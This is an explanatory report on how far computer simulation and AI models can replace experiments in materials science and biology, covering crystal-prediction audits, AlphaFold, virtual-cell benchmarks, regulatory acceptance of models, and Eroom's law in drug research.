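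About 42,000 entries, or 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and promethium, which hardly anyone could use. Cheetham and Seshadri argue that a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful, so they call GNoME's output "a list of proposed compounds". But they consider the approach sound, find most of the overall compositions credible, and expect the list to include some striking new compounds.

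In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind stood by all its claims, pointed to the hundreds of structures made independently, and said it had meant to include known structures with different elements. That answers part of the complaint about novelty, since a familiar structure with new elements can have valuable properties, but not the complaint about false ordering. Ten random entries are too few to estimate how common each fault is, but the symmetry count is much harder to dismiss because it covers the whole list.

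The same mistake occurred with a later system, Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates crystals with requested properties. Its developers synthesized one of these, a hard oxide of tantalum and chromium. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, showed that the product was a disordered compound already in MatterGen's training data. Chemists had first reported a close match in 1971, and the known version is slightly stiffer. A thorough automatic check would compare each prediction with every possible ordering of every known disordered compound, which *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) describes as computationally prohibitive.

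### Predictions tested in the laboratory

In the most informative studies, researchers choose their targets by calculation and then report every attempt to make them. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues did this in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) for 34 metallic and related compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together in an electric arc, reheated some of the samples for a week at 1,000 °C, and compared how well ordered and disordered structures explained each X-ray scan.

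Eight of the 34 target compounds formed, two of them in a different crystal structure from the one predicted to be most stable. Three of the eight were already known, and only three were new by a strict standard. Ten other targets formed a disordered version of the predicted crystal, and eleven separated into several substances. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

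Di Gianluca and colleagues also review earlier tests. Gautier and colleagues searched one family of compounds with a fixed number of bonding electrons, and Narayan and colleagues looked for new sulfides and selenides.

| Test | Targets | Formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, corrected figures | 57 | 36 | None, according to critics |
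| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The hit rates range from 0% to 94%, so no single rate describes simulation in general. The studies also calculate their rates differently. The A-Lab counts partly disordered products as successes, and Prein and colleagues exclude eight samples that they made but could not analyse. With those included, they succeeded in seven of 24 attempts.

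Gautier and colleagues worked on a family of compounds that chemists understand well, and the compounds they obtained in pure form were stable by at least 130 meV per atom. The typical margin for the eight successes of Di Gianluca and colleagues was only about 25 meV. That is small compared with the errors of DFT, although those errors partly cancel between similar compounds.

Simple filters might raise the success rate. Eleven of the 34 targets were stable in one database, had a low predicted chance of disorder, and showed no sign that their atoms would spontaneously shift out of place. Eight of the eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. Trying only those eleven would have cut the attempts per success from about four to 1.4. But the team chose this combination of filters using the same 34 results, so it needs a test on new targets before anyone relies on the threefold reduction.

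### Where simulation is enough and where it fails

Simulation replaces most experiments when the system is small or regular and the question concerns energy or structure. Luise and colleagues could train Skala on computed energies because, for small molecules, these are about as accurate as measured ones. No laboratory could have screened GNoME's billion candidates. In such work, researchers use experiments mainly to check the method.

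Simulation can often check a proposed structure more easily than it can find one. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a new type of crystal structure, found through exploratory laboratory work on compounds of nickel and tin with gadolinium or lutetium. Given the formulas, neither MatterGen nor a second generative model reproduced it within the number of attempts allowed. When supplied with the correct structure, DFT correctly put its energy 36 to 77 meV per atom below that of the structure previously proposed. The earlier structure was an experimental error that had spread into a major database, so better measurements were needed to correct the simulations' starting data.

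Defects are hard to simulate because even tiny concentrations can change a material's properties. One phosphorus atom per million silicon atoms greatly changes how well silicon conducts electricity, but a simulated block of 100 atoms with one foreign atom has 10,000 times that concentration. Researchers can correct for this and study one defect at a time, but they still have to know which defects a real sample contains, and that depends on how it was made. Kedar Hippalgaonkar writes in the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) that models of ideal crystals miss the disorder and defects of many useful materials.

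Interfaces, such as the boundary between a battery's electrode and its electrolyte, need very large simulations. If one crystal repeats every 4.0 ångströms and its neighbour every 4.1, the two line up only every 164 ångströms. A block that wide in both directions and 40 ångströms thick holds roughly 80,000 atoms. DFT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so this block would take about 500 million times as long as a block of 100 atoms. Learned potentials can handle that many atoms, but their training data come mostly from the interiors of crystals, where atoms have very different surroundings from those at an interface.

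Synthesis is the largest gap. Researchers cannot work out how to make a crystal or molecule from the energy of the finished product alone. *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) lists the complexity of synthesis, along with scarce data, as a reason why AI methods from other fields do not carry over easily. Prein and colleagues used models trained on published recipes to choose ingredients and furnace temperatures, and completed the laboratory work in three days, but a third of their samples stuck so firmly to the crucibles that nobody could analyse them.

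## How far can simulation replace experiments on living systems?

Computer models have replaced many experiments for determining the folded shape of a protein. They are much worse at predicting how an unfamiliar cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change, and even the best are still considerably less accurate than a repeat of the experiment. Regulators accept computed results in place of animal tests for only a few narrow questions.

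### Rules and examples

A mechanistic simulation computes what a system will do from known physical and chemical rules. Molecular dynamics works this way, as do models that track a drug from the stomach through the liver and into the blood. A learned model instead uses patterns in the results of earlier experiments to predict the results of new ones.

Mechanistic simulation can in principle predict events nobody has observed, because the rules it is built on still hold in new situations. But it needs a measured number for nearly every step. Describing one enzyme takes at least its top speed and the concentration of its substrate at which it reaches half that speed, and a human cell runs thousands of reactions. Biologists have never measured many of those numbers, and others come from test tubes, where conditions differ from those in a cell.

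A learned model avoids this problem but needs examples of the kind of experiment it is meant to replace. Suppose researchers want to know what happens when they switch off each of 20,000 genes in each of 200 cell types, a total of four million experiments. If a model trained on 5% of them could predict the rest, it would save 3.8 million experiments, but somebody would still have to run the first 200,000. The saving also depends on the rest being similar to the 5%. If the researchers then study a diseased tissue unlike any of the 200 cell types, the model will have been trained on little relevant data, and they can test its accuracy only by running some of the new experiments.

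### AlphaFold and the structures behind it

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, is the strongest case for replacing experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold usually predicts it from the amino acid sequence within minutes or hours.

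The evidence comes from CASP, a blind test held every two years in which entrants are given protein sequences and predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 placed the protein's backbone with a typical error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predicted structures, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories had determined at the time of the release.

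DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. A common estimate of the average cost is about $100,000 per structure, which would put the cost of the training set at about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. These comparisons add a large amount of evidence that has no close equivalent for predicting how a cell responds to a drug.

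AlphaFold works best on proteins that hold a stable shape and have many known relatives. It gives a confidence score for each amino acid. In 2021 DeepMind reported confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, when experimental structures covered only 17%. Many of the low scores fall in flexible stretches that have no fixed shape. Even high-scoring predictions are less reliable than experimental structures. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with X-ray data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. In the most confident regions, typical errors were about twice those of good experimental structures, and around 10% of the most confident predictions had substantial errors. Such errors matter to a chemist trying to fit a drug into a pocket a few ångströms wide.

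AlphaFold normally predicts one shape for a protein, but many proteins work by moving between several shapes. Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) tested it on proteins that switch between two different folds. AlphaFold found both folds for about 35% of the proteins that were probably in its training data, but for only one of seven that were not. This suggests that its success with such proteins comes partly from memorized structures.

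A protein's shape alone also doesn't show how tightly a drug will bind to it. Newer models such as Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, predict binding strength, but they were trained to do so on large numbers of laboratory measurements. The structure doesn't show what will happen to a cell or a patient when a drug blocks the protein, and predicting that takes a model of the cell.

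### Predicting the effect of a gene change

"Virtual cell" usually means a learned model that predicts how an intervention changes a cell's gene activity. The training data come mainly from Perturb-seq experiments, in which biologists turn a gene up or down in many cells. They then count the RNA copies made from every gene in each cell, because a more active gene generally produces more RNA.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, large networks already trained on the gene activity of millions of cells. The main test used data from a line of leukaemia cells in which researchers had boosted the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted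 the effects of the other half. The team repeated this with five random splits and measured the error over the 1,000 most active genes.

The baseline added the logarithms of the two genes' separate effects. For example, if boosting gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and boosting gene B triples it, the baseline predicts that boosting both will multiply it by six. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

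Adding up the genes' separate effects is hard to beat as a prediction because genes rarely interact strongly. Only 5,035 of 124,000 measurements, about 4%, differed clearly from the sum. Biologists would most want a model to find these exceptions, but none of the models found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

The team also tested the models' predictions for changes to single genes that had not been changed in the training data. None of the models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response to all the other changes. A linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different cell line consistently performed best. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only a little, so the useful information came mainly from experiments much like those the model was meant to replace.

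The study used four datasets, all from cancer cells, and it predates the newest models.

### Do the benchmarks measure the right thing?

Critics object that a model can do well on the usual scores without predicting the effects of an intervention. Suppose switching off a gene changes the activity of 20 other genes and leaves 9,980 unchanged. A model that predicts no change is right about 99.8% of these genes, and its predicted activity profile correlates almost perfectly with the real one. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports a model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with overall gene activity but only 0.18 with the change in activity.

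Averaging the error over all genes causes a similar problem, because it hides errors on the few genes that respond. Scoring only the change from untreated cells helps, but many interventions trigger the same general response, such as stress. A model that always predicts this average response can score well without distinguishing one gene from another. *Diversity by Design* (2025) lists several benchmarks in which that average matched or beat leading models, and *Systema* (Viñas Torné and colleagues, 2025) found much the same across ten datasets.

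These faults could also hide real skill in the deep models. Palla's *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* describes scores that give more weight to the genes that respond and compare each model with a repeat of the experiment. Some models look better on such scores, and the 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question open. But better scoring could not have improved the results of three of the models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested, because their predictions for most genes were the same whichever gene the researchers had changed.

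### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual contest based partly on CASP. The contest tests whether a model can replace a Perturb-seq experiment.

Entrants in the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge received the results of some of 300 gene knockdowns, which reduce a gene's activity, in human embryonic stem cells and predicted the results of others. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concludes that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on every measure. Entrants could improve one score by exaggerating every predicted change, and the scoring did not penalize average errors for being larger than the baseline's, as they were for almost every model. LaPierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, praises the contest's ambition but says its scores had substantial problems.

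The 2026 contest had a harder task and six scores instead of three. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that biologists most need predictions for cells they cannot easily experiment on, such as rare cells or diseased cells that will not grow in a dish. Entrants therefore saw only untreated cells from each new cell line and had to predict the effects of 300 gene knockdowns. A score of 0 means a prediction was no better than the average response, and 1 means it was as good as repeating the experiment. The organisers simulated that repeat by comparing one half of the real cells with the other.

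Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencers, won with 0.44, so its model was a little less than halfway from a crude average to a repeat of the experiment. Two independent researchers, entering as FlowState, came second with 0.33. Most entries did far worse. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a median of 0.07 in the earlier validation round. Their own entry, which AI agents built over a month under human guidance for about $7,700, scored 0.22 and came 102nd of 807.

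The leading teams all started from real experiments. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, in *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), explains that they looked up what each knockdown had done in other cells and adjusted the result for the new cells. Public data from two other cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 genes, so the contest tested predictions for new cells, with almost no new interventions. FlowState combined 222 public datasets and used no ready-made foundation model. Illumina (2026) credits its performance to its Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of gene changes in more than 200 cell lines. One contest can't show how much Illumina's data contributed and how much its method did, but the best virtual cell so far drew on an exceptionally large number of real experiments.

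### What the newest models can and cannot transfer

How well a model does depends on which part of the question is new to it. The table gives results from three 2026 tests.

| What the model had not seen | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A known gene change in a known cell line, but never the two together | OCCAM | Predicted the average change slightly better than half of the real data did |
| The cell line | Virtual Cell Challenge | Winner scored 0.44, where 1 matches a repeat |
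| A pair of genes, neither seen before | VCBench | Wrong direction for 36% of the most strongly affected genes |
| A drug with an unfamiliar chemical core | VCBench | Two models got 81% of directions right, but predicted changes less than a third of the true size |

Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026) tested OCCAM, a fairly simple neural network, on 611 gene changes in liver-derived cells after training it on the same changes in other cells. In cell lines that were entirely new to it, OCCAM was still the best of the models they compared at distinguishing one gene change from another, but they say predicting the actual activity levels remains difficult.

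*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including three simple baselines. When the test used cancer cell lines deliberately chosen to differ from those in the training data, the correlation between predicted and true responses was only 3% lower than for randomly chosen lines. But the models' lists of the 50 most affected genes overlapped 21% less with the true lists. A laboratory using a model to find these genes would hardly notice the decline if it relied on the correlation.

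CellGemma, which Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania published on 1 December 2026, is the most ambitious of the new models. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained it on 564 million cells (*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, 2026). They had it predict only how each response differs from the average response, so that it would not relearn the average. Across 32 tests with new drugs, genes, cells or donors, it recovered 49% of the signal that can be recovered given the noise in the data. Using the average response as the prediction recovered 33%, and the best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31%.

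The team then used the model to choose real experiments. They had it screen 15,000 compounds, and a knockdown of every gene, for ways to make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can attack. In laboratory tests, some compounds raised levels of the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines. The model reduced the number of candidates to test, much as simulation does for materials, but the team still needed laboratory tests to find out which ones worked and in which cells.

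### Simulating a whole bacterium

Simulating a cell from its chemistry does not require thousands of earlier Perturb-seq experiments. The most complete attempt simulates JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome researchers cut to 493 genes, about a ninth as many as the gut bacterium *E. coli* has. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated its whole life cycle of about 100 minutes in space and time. The model covers DNA copying, RNA and protein production, metabolism, growth and division. It follows molecules instead of individual atoms.

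Simulating one 105-minute cell cycle took six days on a supercomputer, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Deliver 4D Whole-Cell Simulation That Replicates Minimal Bacterium's Full Life Cycle*. One graphics processor handled the chromosome and another handled everything else. The simulation ran about 82 times slower than the living cell, so it doesn't save time. But it lets researchers follow every modelled molecule at once, which no microscope can do.

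On average, the simulated cells divided within about two minutes of the real time. This is weaker evidence than a blind prediction, because the team used microscope images of real cells to constrain growth, and the University of Illinois says experiments repeatedly guided the work. The rules themselves also have gaps. When researchers built the bacterium's immediate predecessor in 2016, they did not know what 149 of its 473 genes did.

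A human cell would be far harder to simulate. A typical one has perhaps 60,000 times the volume of this bacterium. If computing time grew only in proportion to volume, the same two processors would take about 1,000 years to simulate 105 minutes. More processors would shorten that, but the reaction rates would still be missing.

### Drugs in the body, and the animal tests that models replace

Mechanistic models are more useful when the question is simple enough to need only a few numbers. To predict how long a drug stays in the body, for example, pharmacologists treat the organs as compartments connected by blood flow. In the simplest version, with one compartment, the time for half of the drug to disappear is:

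half-life = 0.693 × *V* / *CL*

Here *V* is the volume the drug spreads through and *CL* is its clearance, the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each hour. With a volume of 40 litres and a clearance of 10 litres an hour, the half-life is 2.8 hours. If a second medicine blocks the liver enzyme responsible for 80% of the clearance, the half-life rises to 14 hours and total exposure to the drug rises fivefold.

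The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts fuller versions of this calculation in place of some human trials. For example, the 2013 label for the cancer drug ibrutinib included simulated interactions with two common medicines. The company had already measured the effect of a stronger enzyme blocker in people, so the model only had to estimate effects between known results.

Authorities have also accepted computed evidence in place of particular animal tests:

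| Authority | Question | Evidence accepted | Animal test it can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2008 | Is software that controls an insulin pump ready for a human trial? | Simulated trials on 300 virtual patients | Trials of the software in animals |
| US Environmental Protection Agency, 2015 | Does a chemical act like oestrogen? | A model that combines 18 laboratory tests | Measuring growth of the uterus in rats |
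| OECD, 2021 | Does a chemical cause skin allergies? | Fixed rules for combining laboratory tests, in some cases with a software prediction | A lymph-node test in mice |

All of these questions are narrow, and scientists had plenty of earlier results to check the models against. The models also depend on physical measurements. The diabetes simulator is based on detailed measurements of how 204 healthy people processed a meal, and the oestrogen model needs new laboratory tests for every chemical.

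Simulations can predict some drug effects in people more accurately than animal studies. Passini and colleagues (2017) simulated human heart cells to predict which of 62 drugs cause dangerous heart rhythms in patients. The simulation was right for 89% of the drugs, compared with up to 75% for the animal studies they cite. It had the advantage of representing human cells, but it still needed laboratory measurements of how each drug affects them.

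In December 2022 the US Congress removed the requirement to test every new drug on animals and listed computer models among the alternatives. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to phase out much of the animal testing of antibody drugs. Neither step requires the FDA to accept any particular model. A company still has to show that its model is suitable for the question, usually by comparing the model's predictions with experiments.

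### What would count as a successful replacement?

A model can replace an experiment if it predicts new results about as accurately as a second run of the experiment would. AlphaFold came close to this standard for many protein structures at CASP. The best virtual cell models have not yet reached it for cells outside their training data.

The standard is easier to meet when the experiment is noisy. Suppose two runs of an experiment have independent errors and correlate at *r*. A perfect prediction of the true effect would then correlate with either run at √*r*. If *r* is 0.5, that is 0.71, so a model that reaches 0.5 has matched a repeat but is still far from perfect. This is how OCCAM could outperform half of the real data. If *r* is only 0.2, a model can match a repeat while correlating at just 0.45 with the true effect. The CellGemma team notes that repeated cell experiments often agree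 only modestly, especially when the intervention has a weak effect.

A convincing test would therefore use experiments that give similar results when repeated, preferably in more than one laboratory. The 2026 Challenge compared two halves of the same experiment, which shared reagents, instruments and staff. The test should also include interventions as unfamiliar as those researchers hope to simulate instead of testing. In the Challenge, 298 of the 300 gene changes had already been measured elsewhere.

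A model that meets this standard for only some predictions could still save many experiments if it reliably indicates which ones. AlphaFold's confidence scores already let biologists decide which structures to check. A virtual cell with equally good scores could replace experiments on familiar cases, leaving only the rest to be tested in the laboratory. But even a perfect virtual cell would predict only the activity of genes in a dish, which may be a poor guide to whether a drug helps a patient.

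## Have earlier jumps in experimental throughput produced more discoveries?

The record is mixed. In the late twentieth century, drug companies learned to make and test molecules hundreds of times faster, yet the number of new drugs per dollar of research kept falling. Faster DNA sequencing, by contrast, has led to many discoveries. Robots that run far more experiments can therefore ease the experimental bottleneck in some fields and barely affect it in others, depending largely on what the experiments measure.

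### Eroom's law

Chemists once made candidate drugs mostly one at a time. Combinatorial chemistry joins building blocks in every possible combination, so three sets of 100 blocks can give a million molecules (100 × 100 × 100). In high-throughput screening, robots put each molecule into its own tiny well and test it, usually against a single isolated protein.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite an estimate that combinatorial chemistry increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of screening a collection against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays takes at least 1,000 times fewer hours of labour than it did 50 years earlier.

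Over the same decades, drug research became much less productive. The number of new drugs that the FDA approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a total fall of about a hundredfold. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Companies spent far more on each approved drug, mainly because of the many candidates that failed, while the number of approvals each year did not fall.

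The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell reports in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that annual approvals stayed between 20 and 30 for years before that and have roughly doubled since. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. But half of the 46 were for rare diseases, and Scannell notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen.

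The upturn is small compared with the earlier fall, and costs are still rising. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that 20 of the largest drug companies spent an average of $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. Colin Terry, a partner at Deloitte, says AI has not yet reduced research costs across the industry and has probably helped raise them. Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* (2026) puts the expected return on research at 7.0%, but only 2.9% without the new obesity and diabetes drugs.

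Companies are also developing many more drugs at once. According to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026), the number in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, before dipping slightly. The pipeline quadrupled while approvals roughly doubled. Some of the newer candidates may still succeed, since drugs take more than a decade to develop.

### Why a better test can beat a faster one

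Scannell and Bosley offer an explanation based on predictive validity, which is how well a test's results correlate with the outcome that matters. In drug research, that outcome is usually benefit in patients.

Their model gives every candidate molecule two scores, one for its result in a laboratory test and one for how well it would do in patients. Both scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them, ρ, is the test's predictive validity. The company keeps only molecules whose test score exceeds a cut-off. A molecule succeeds if its patient score exceeds a second cut-off, which the company doesn't control.

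Higher throughput lets the company be choosier. If it needs one molecule and can test 1,000, it can demand a test score in the top 0.1%, which means at least 3.09. If it can test 10,000, it can demand at least 3.72. A molecule's expected score in patients is its test score multiplied by ρ:

| Change | Expected score in patients at the cut-off |
|---|---|
| 1,000 molecules, ρ = 0.4 | 0.4 × 3.09 = 1.24 |
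| 10,000 molecules, ρ = 0.4 | 0.4 × 3.72 = 1.49 |
| 1,000 molecules, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 × 3.09 = 1.55 |

Running ten times as many tests raises the expected score by only 20%, because very high scores are rare on a bell curve. Raising ρ by 0.1 increases the expected score by 25%.

The company ultimately cares about how many of its chosen molecules work. Suppose that 1% of all the candidates would succeed in patients. The model then gives these success rates for the molecules that pass the test:

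| Predictive validity (ρ) | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

The table shows that a hundredfold increase in throughput helps a great deal when the test is good but hardly at all when it is very poor. An industry could also become much faster and still do worse. If throughput rises a hundredfold while ρ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the success rate drops from 35% to 28%.

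Poor tests also reject good molecules. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good enough, and all the candidates go through four tests that each accept the top tenth. If every correlation is 0.9, the company screens 22 candidates for each good one it finds, and 9% of those that pass all four tests aren't good enough. If every correlation is 0.3, those figures rise to about 739 candidates and 52%.

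The model doesn't include how much work it would take to raise ρ by 0.1. It might take one good idea or 20 years of biology, whereas a company can raise throughput by buying another robot. ρ also can't be measured precisely, because that would mean testing many molecules in people, including many that the laboratory tests had rejected. Scannell and Bosley concede that estimates will be educated guesses at best. They suspect that this is one reason companies favoured throughput, which managers can count and report.

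Some historical evidence supports their argument. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers tried relatively few compounds but often tested them in patients early, and many important drugs date from that period. Doctors still find new uses for existing drugs by observing their patients, even though they have only about 1,000 approved molecules.

### Other explanations for the decline

Eroom's law describes a whole industry over 60 years, so much else changed besides the number of molecules tested.

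The simplest explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely define what made a drug easy to find, and often use the decline they are trying to explain as evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find. Old discoveries can also look easier in hindsight than they were. Chemists have not run out of molecules, because the number they could make is practically unlimited.

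Regulation also became stricter. Since 1962, US law has required companies to show that a drug is effective as well as safe, which means larger and more expensive trials. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today. Scannell thinks these experiments may have been extremely productive. If so, better ethics meant losing a test with very high predictive validity.

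Scannell now gives the most weight to competition from older drugs. When a drug's patent expires, its price usually falls to about a tenth of what it was, and the drug works as well as before. Generics have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% today. A new blood-pressure drug has to beat several good ones that cost almost nothing, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where researchers have had little success.

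This shift may also have lowered predictive validity. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted well which drugs would work in people. They led to good drugs, which left little reason to keep using the tests. The diseases that remain untreated tend to be those without a good laboratory test.

In the model, a higher standard for success can lower the success rate as much as a worse test does. With ρ at 0.4 and the best 1 in 1,000 chosen, 14% of the chosen molecules succeed if 1% of all candidates are good enough. If better competitors or stricter regulators raise the standard so that only 0.1% are good enough, the success rate falls to 2.9%. A hundredfold increase in throughput would raise it only to 7.9%.

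Faster screening may therefore not have made drug research worse, and may even have helped, since the decline might have been steeper without it. But an 800-fold gain at one stage did not prevent a hundredfold loss overall. Anyone who expects robotic laboratories to transform medicine needs a reason to think this increase in throughput will turn out differently.

### Why DNA sequencing paid off

DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster between the 1970s and the 2010s, and biologists have used the extra capacity to learn things they could not have learned otherwise. They can trace outbreaks by comparing viral genomes, and they needed sequencing to work out what CRISPR does in bacteria.

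The diagnosis of rare genetic diseases shows why speed was so useful in sequencing. A person's DNA differs from a standard human genome in several million places. If a child has a severe disorder that neither parent has, doctors can sequence all three genomes, each billions of letters long, and look for changes that appear only in the child. This typically narrows the millions of differences to about 70, of which only one or two fall in the parts of the genome that encode proteins.

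In this case, the sequencer measures almost exactly what the doctor wants to know. Drug screening is less direct, because a molecule that binds to an isolated protein may still fail to reach the right tissue, or the protein may have little to do with the disease. Sequencing results also stay useful for longer. Biologists can compare a new genome with every earlier one, while a result showing that a molecule does not bind to one protein is of little use to a team working on another.

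Sequencing has also improved drug research where a disease has a simple genetic cause. Researchers can identify patients who share a genetic fault and build a laboratory test around it, which raises predictive validity. Scannell and Bosley think this explains the rise in approvals since about 2012, which was concentrated in rare diseases and particular types of cancer. Sequencing has helped much less with common diseases, where many genes each have a small effect. The cost of the average drug kept rising even as sequencing became a billion times faster.

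### Recursion's clinical results

Recursion is a more recent test of massive experimentation. Its robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, and AI compares their photographs of whole cells to find which treatments make diseased cells look healthier. This kind of test might have higher predictive validity than one on an isolated protein, because the molecule has to enter a living cell and have a useful effect there. It still doesn't show how the molecule affects the rest of the body.

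Recursion has taken several drugs into trials but has none on the market. Its best-known early candidate, REC-994, was for a disease that causes malformed blood vessels in the brain. In 2024 the first results of a mid-stage trial suggested that the drug was safe and might shrink the malformations. Longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, along with two others that had reached trials.

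Recursion's most advanced drug candidate is REC-4881, for the inherited condition familial adenomatous polyposis (FAP). People with FAP develop hundreds of growths in the bowel, which almost always lead to cancer unless surgeons remove the colon. In results from December 2025, 12 weeks of treatment reduced the total size of the growths by a median of 43% in 12 patients. The trial had no control group. Griffith (2026), in *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug*, reports that the company has agreed the design of a late-stage trial with the FDA and will start it in the second half of 2027. "AI-discovered" overstates the platform's role, because Recursion licensed the molecule from the drug company Takeda and used its platform to find a new use for it.

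Three abandoned drugs are weak evidence against Recursion. Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute, told Scientific American that drug development fails 90% of the time. At that rate, three candidates would all fail 73% of the time (0.9³). The company also chose these drugs years ago, before its laboratory reached its present scale. In a more recent sign of some commercial interest, Recursion (2026) announced in August that the drug company Genentech had moved a neuroscience target from their collaboration into a joint discovery programme, though the programme is still a long way from producing a treatment.

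Other companies' results are also inconclusive. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that few AI-discovered drugs have reached trials. Those few tend to do better than traditional drugs in the first phase, but the advantage may not last. First-phase trials mainly test safety and how the body handles a drug, which depend heavily on the drug's chemistry. Only later trials show whether it helps patients. Verge Genomics, for example, used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get past an early trial.

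Ringeisen sees two ways to deal with the 90% failure rate. Researchers can automate and run vastly more experiments with the same failure rate, or build better models of disease, as his institute does. The first would produce more drugs, but getting ten times as many would require ten times as many trials. If a better disease model raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, a company would need five candidates per approved drug instead of ten.

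### Intelligence or throughput?

Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences thinks intelligence, not throughput, limits the greatest discoveries. He expects brute force to produce a slightly better drug. "But it's not going to get you the next breakthrough," he told Scientific American. Lila sells AI for scientific reasoning, so he has a commercial interest in this view, although the company also runs automated laboratories.

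If Beam is right, people who expect fast progress lose much of their argument from massive experimentation, at least for breakthroughs. Their argument from better reasoning becomes stronger, because AI could relieve a shortage of intelligence. Sceptics can cite Beam against the idea that enough robots will transform science, but they cannot also accept his claim that experiments were not the main limit.

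The history of drug research fits the first half of Beam's view, that brute force disappoints, better than the second. Scannell says it is fairly easy to come up with ideas for treating Alzheimer's or advanced cancer but hard to find the few that work, because laboratory tests are poor guides and human trials are slow and expensive. As of 2018, companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, and had chosen them with laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

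An intelligent enough AI might design better tests. Companies have had little incentive to develop them, because once a new disease model has led to a drug that works in patients, competitors can copy the approach without having paid for the model. AI could make development cheaper, but someone would still have to check whether a new test predicts what happens in people. Scannell and Bosley suggest trying tests on drugs whose effects in patients are already known, which would need no new trials. This should work best for diseases that already have several effective drugs, and least well for diseases like Alzheimer's, where better tests are most needed.

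## How do forecasts of AI-accelerated science model the experimental bottleneck?

Most forecasts reduce the experimental bottleneck to one number, the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input to research, such as thinking, can replace another, such as experiments. Nobody has measured this elasticity for laboratory science, and small changes in it greatly change the forecast. Suppose thinking and experiments count equally today, and AI supplies unlimited thinking while the number of experiments stays the same. Research then becomes twice as fast if the elasticity is 0.5, 16 times as fast if it is 0.8, and faster without limit if it is 1.

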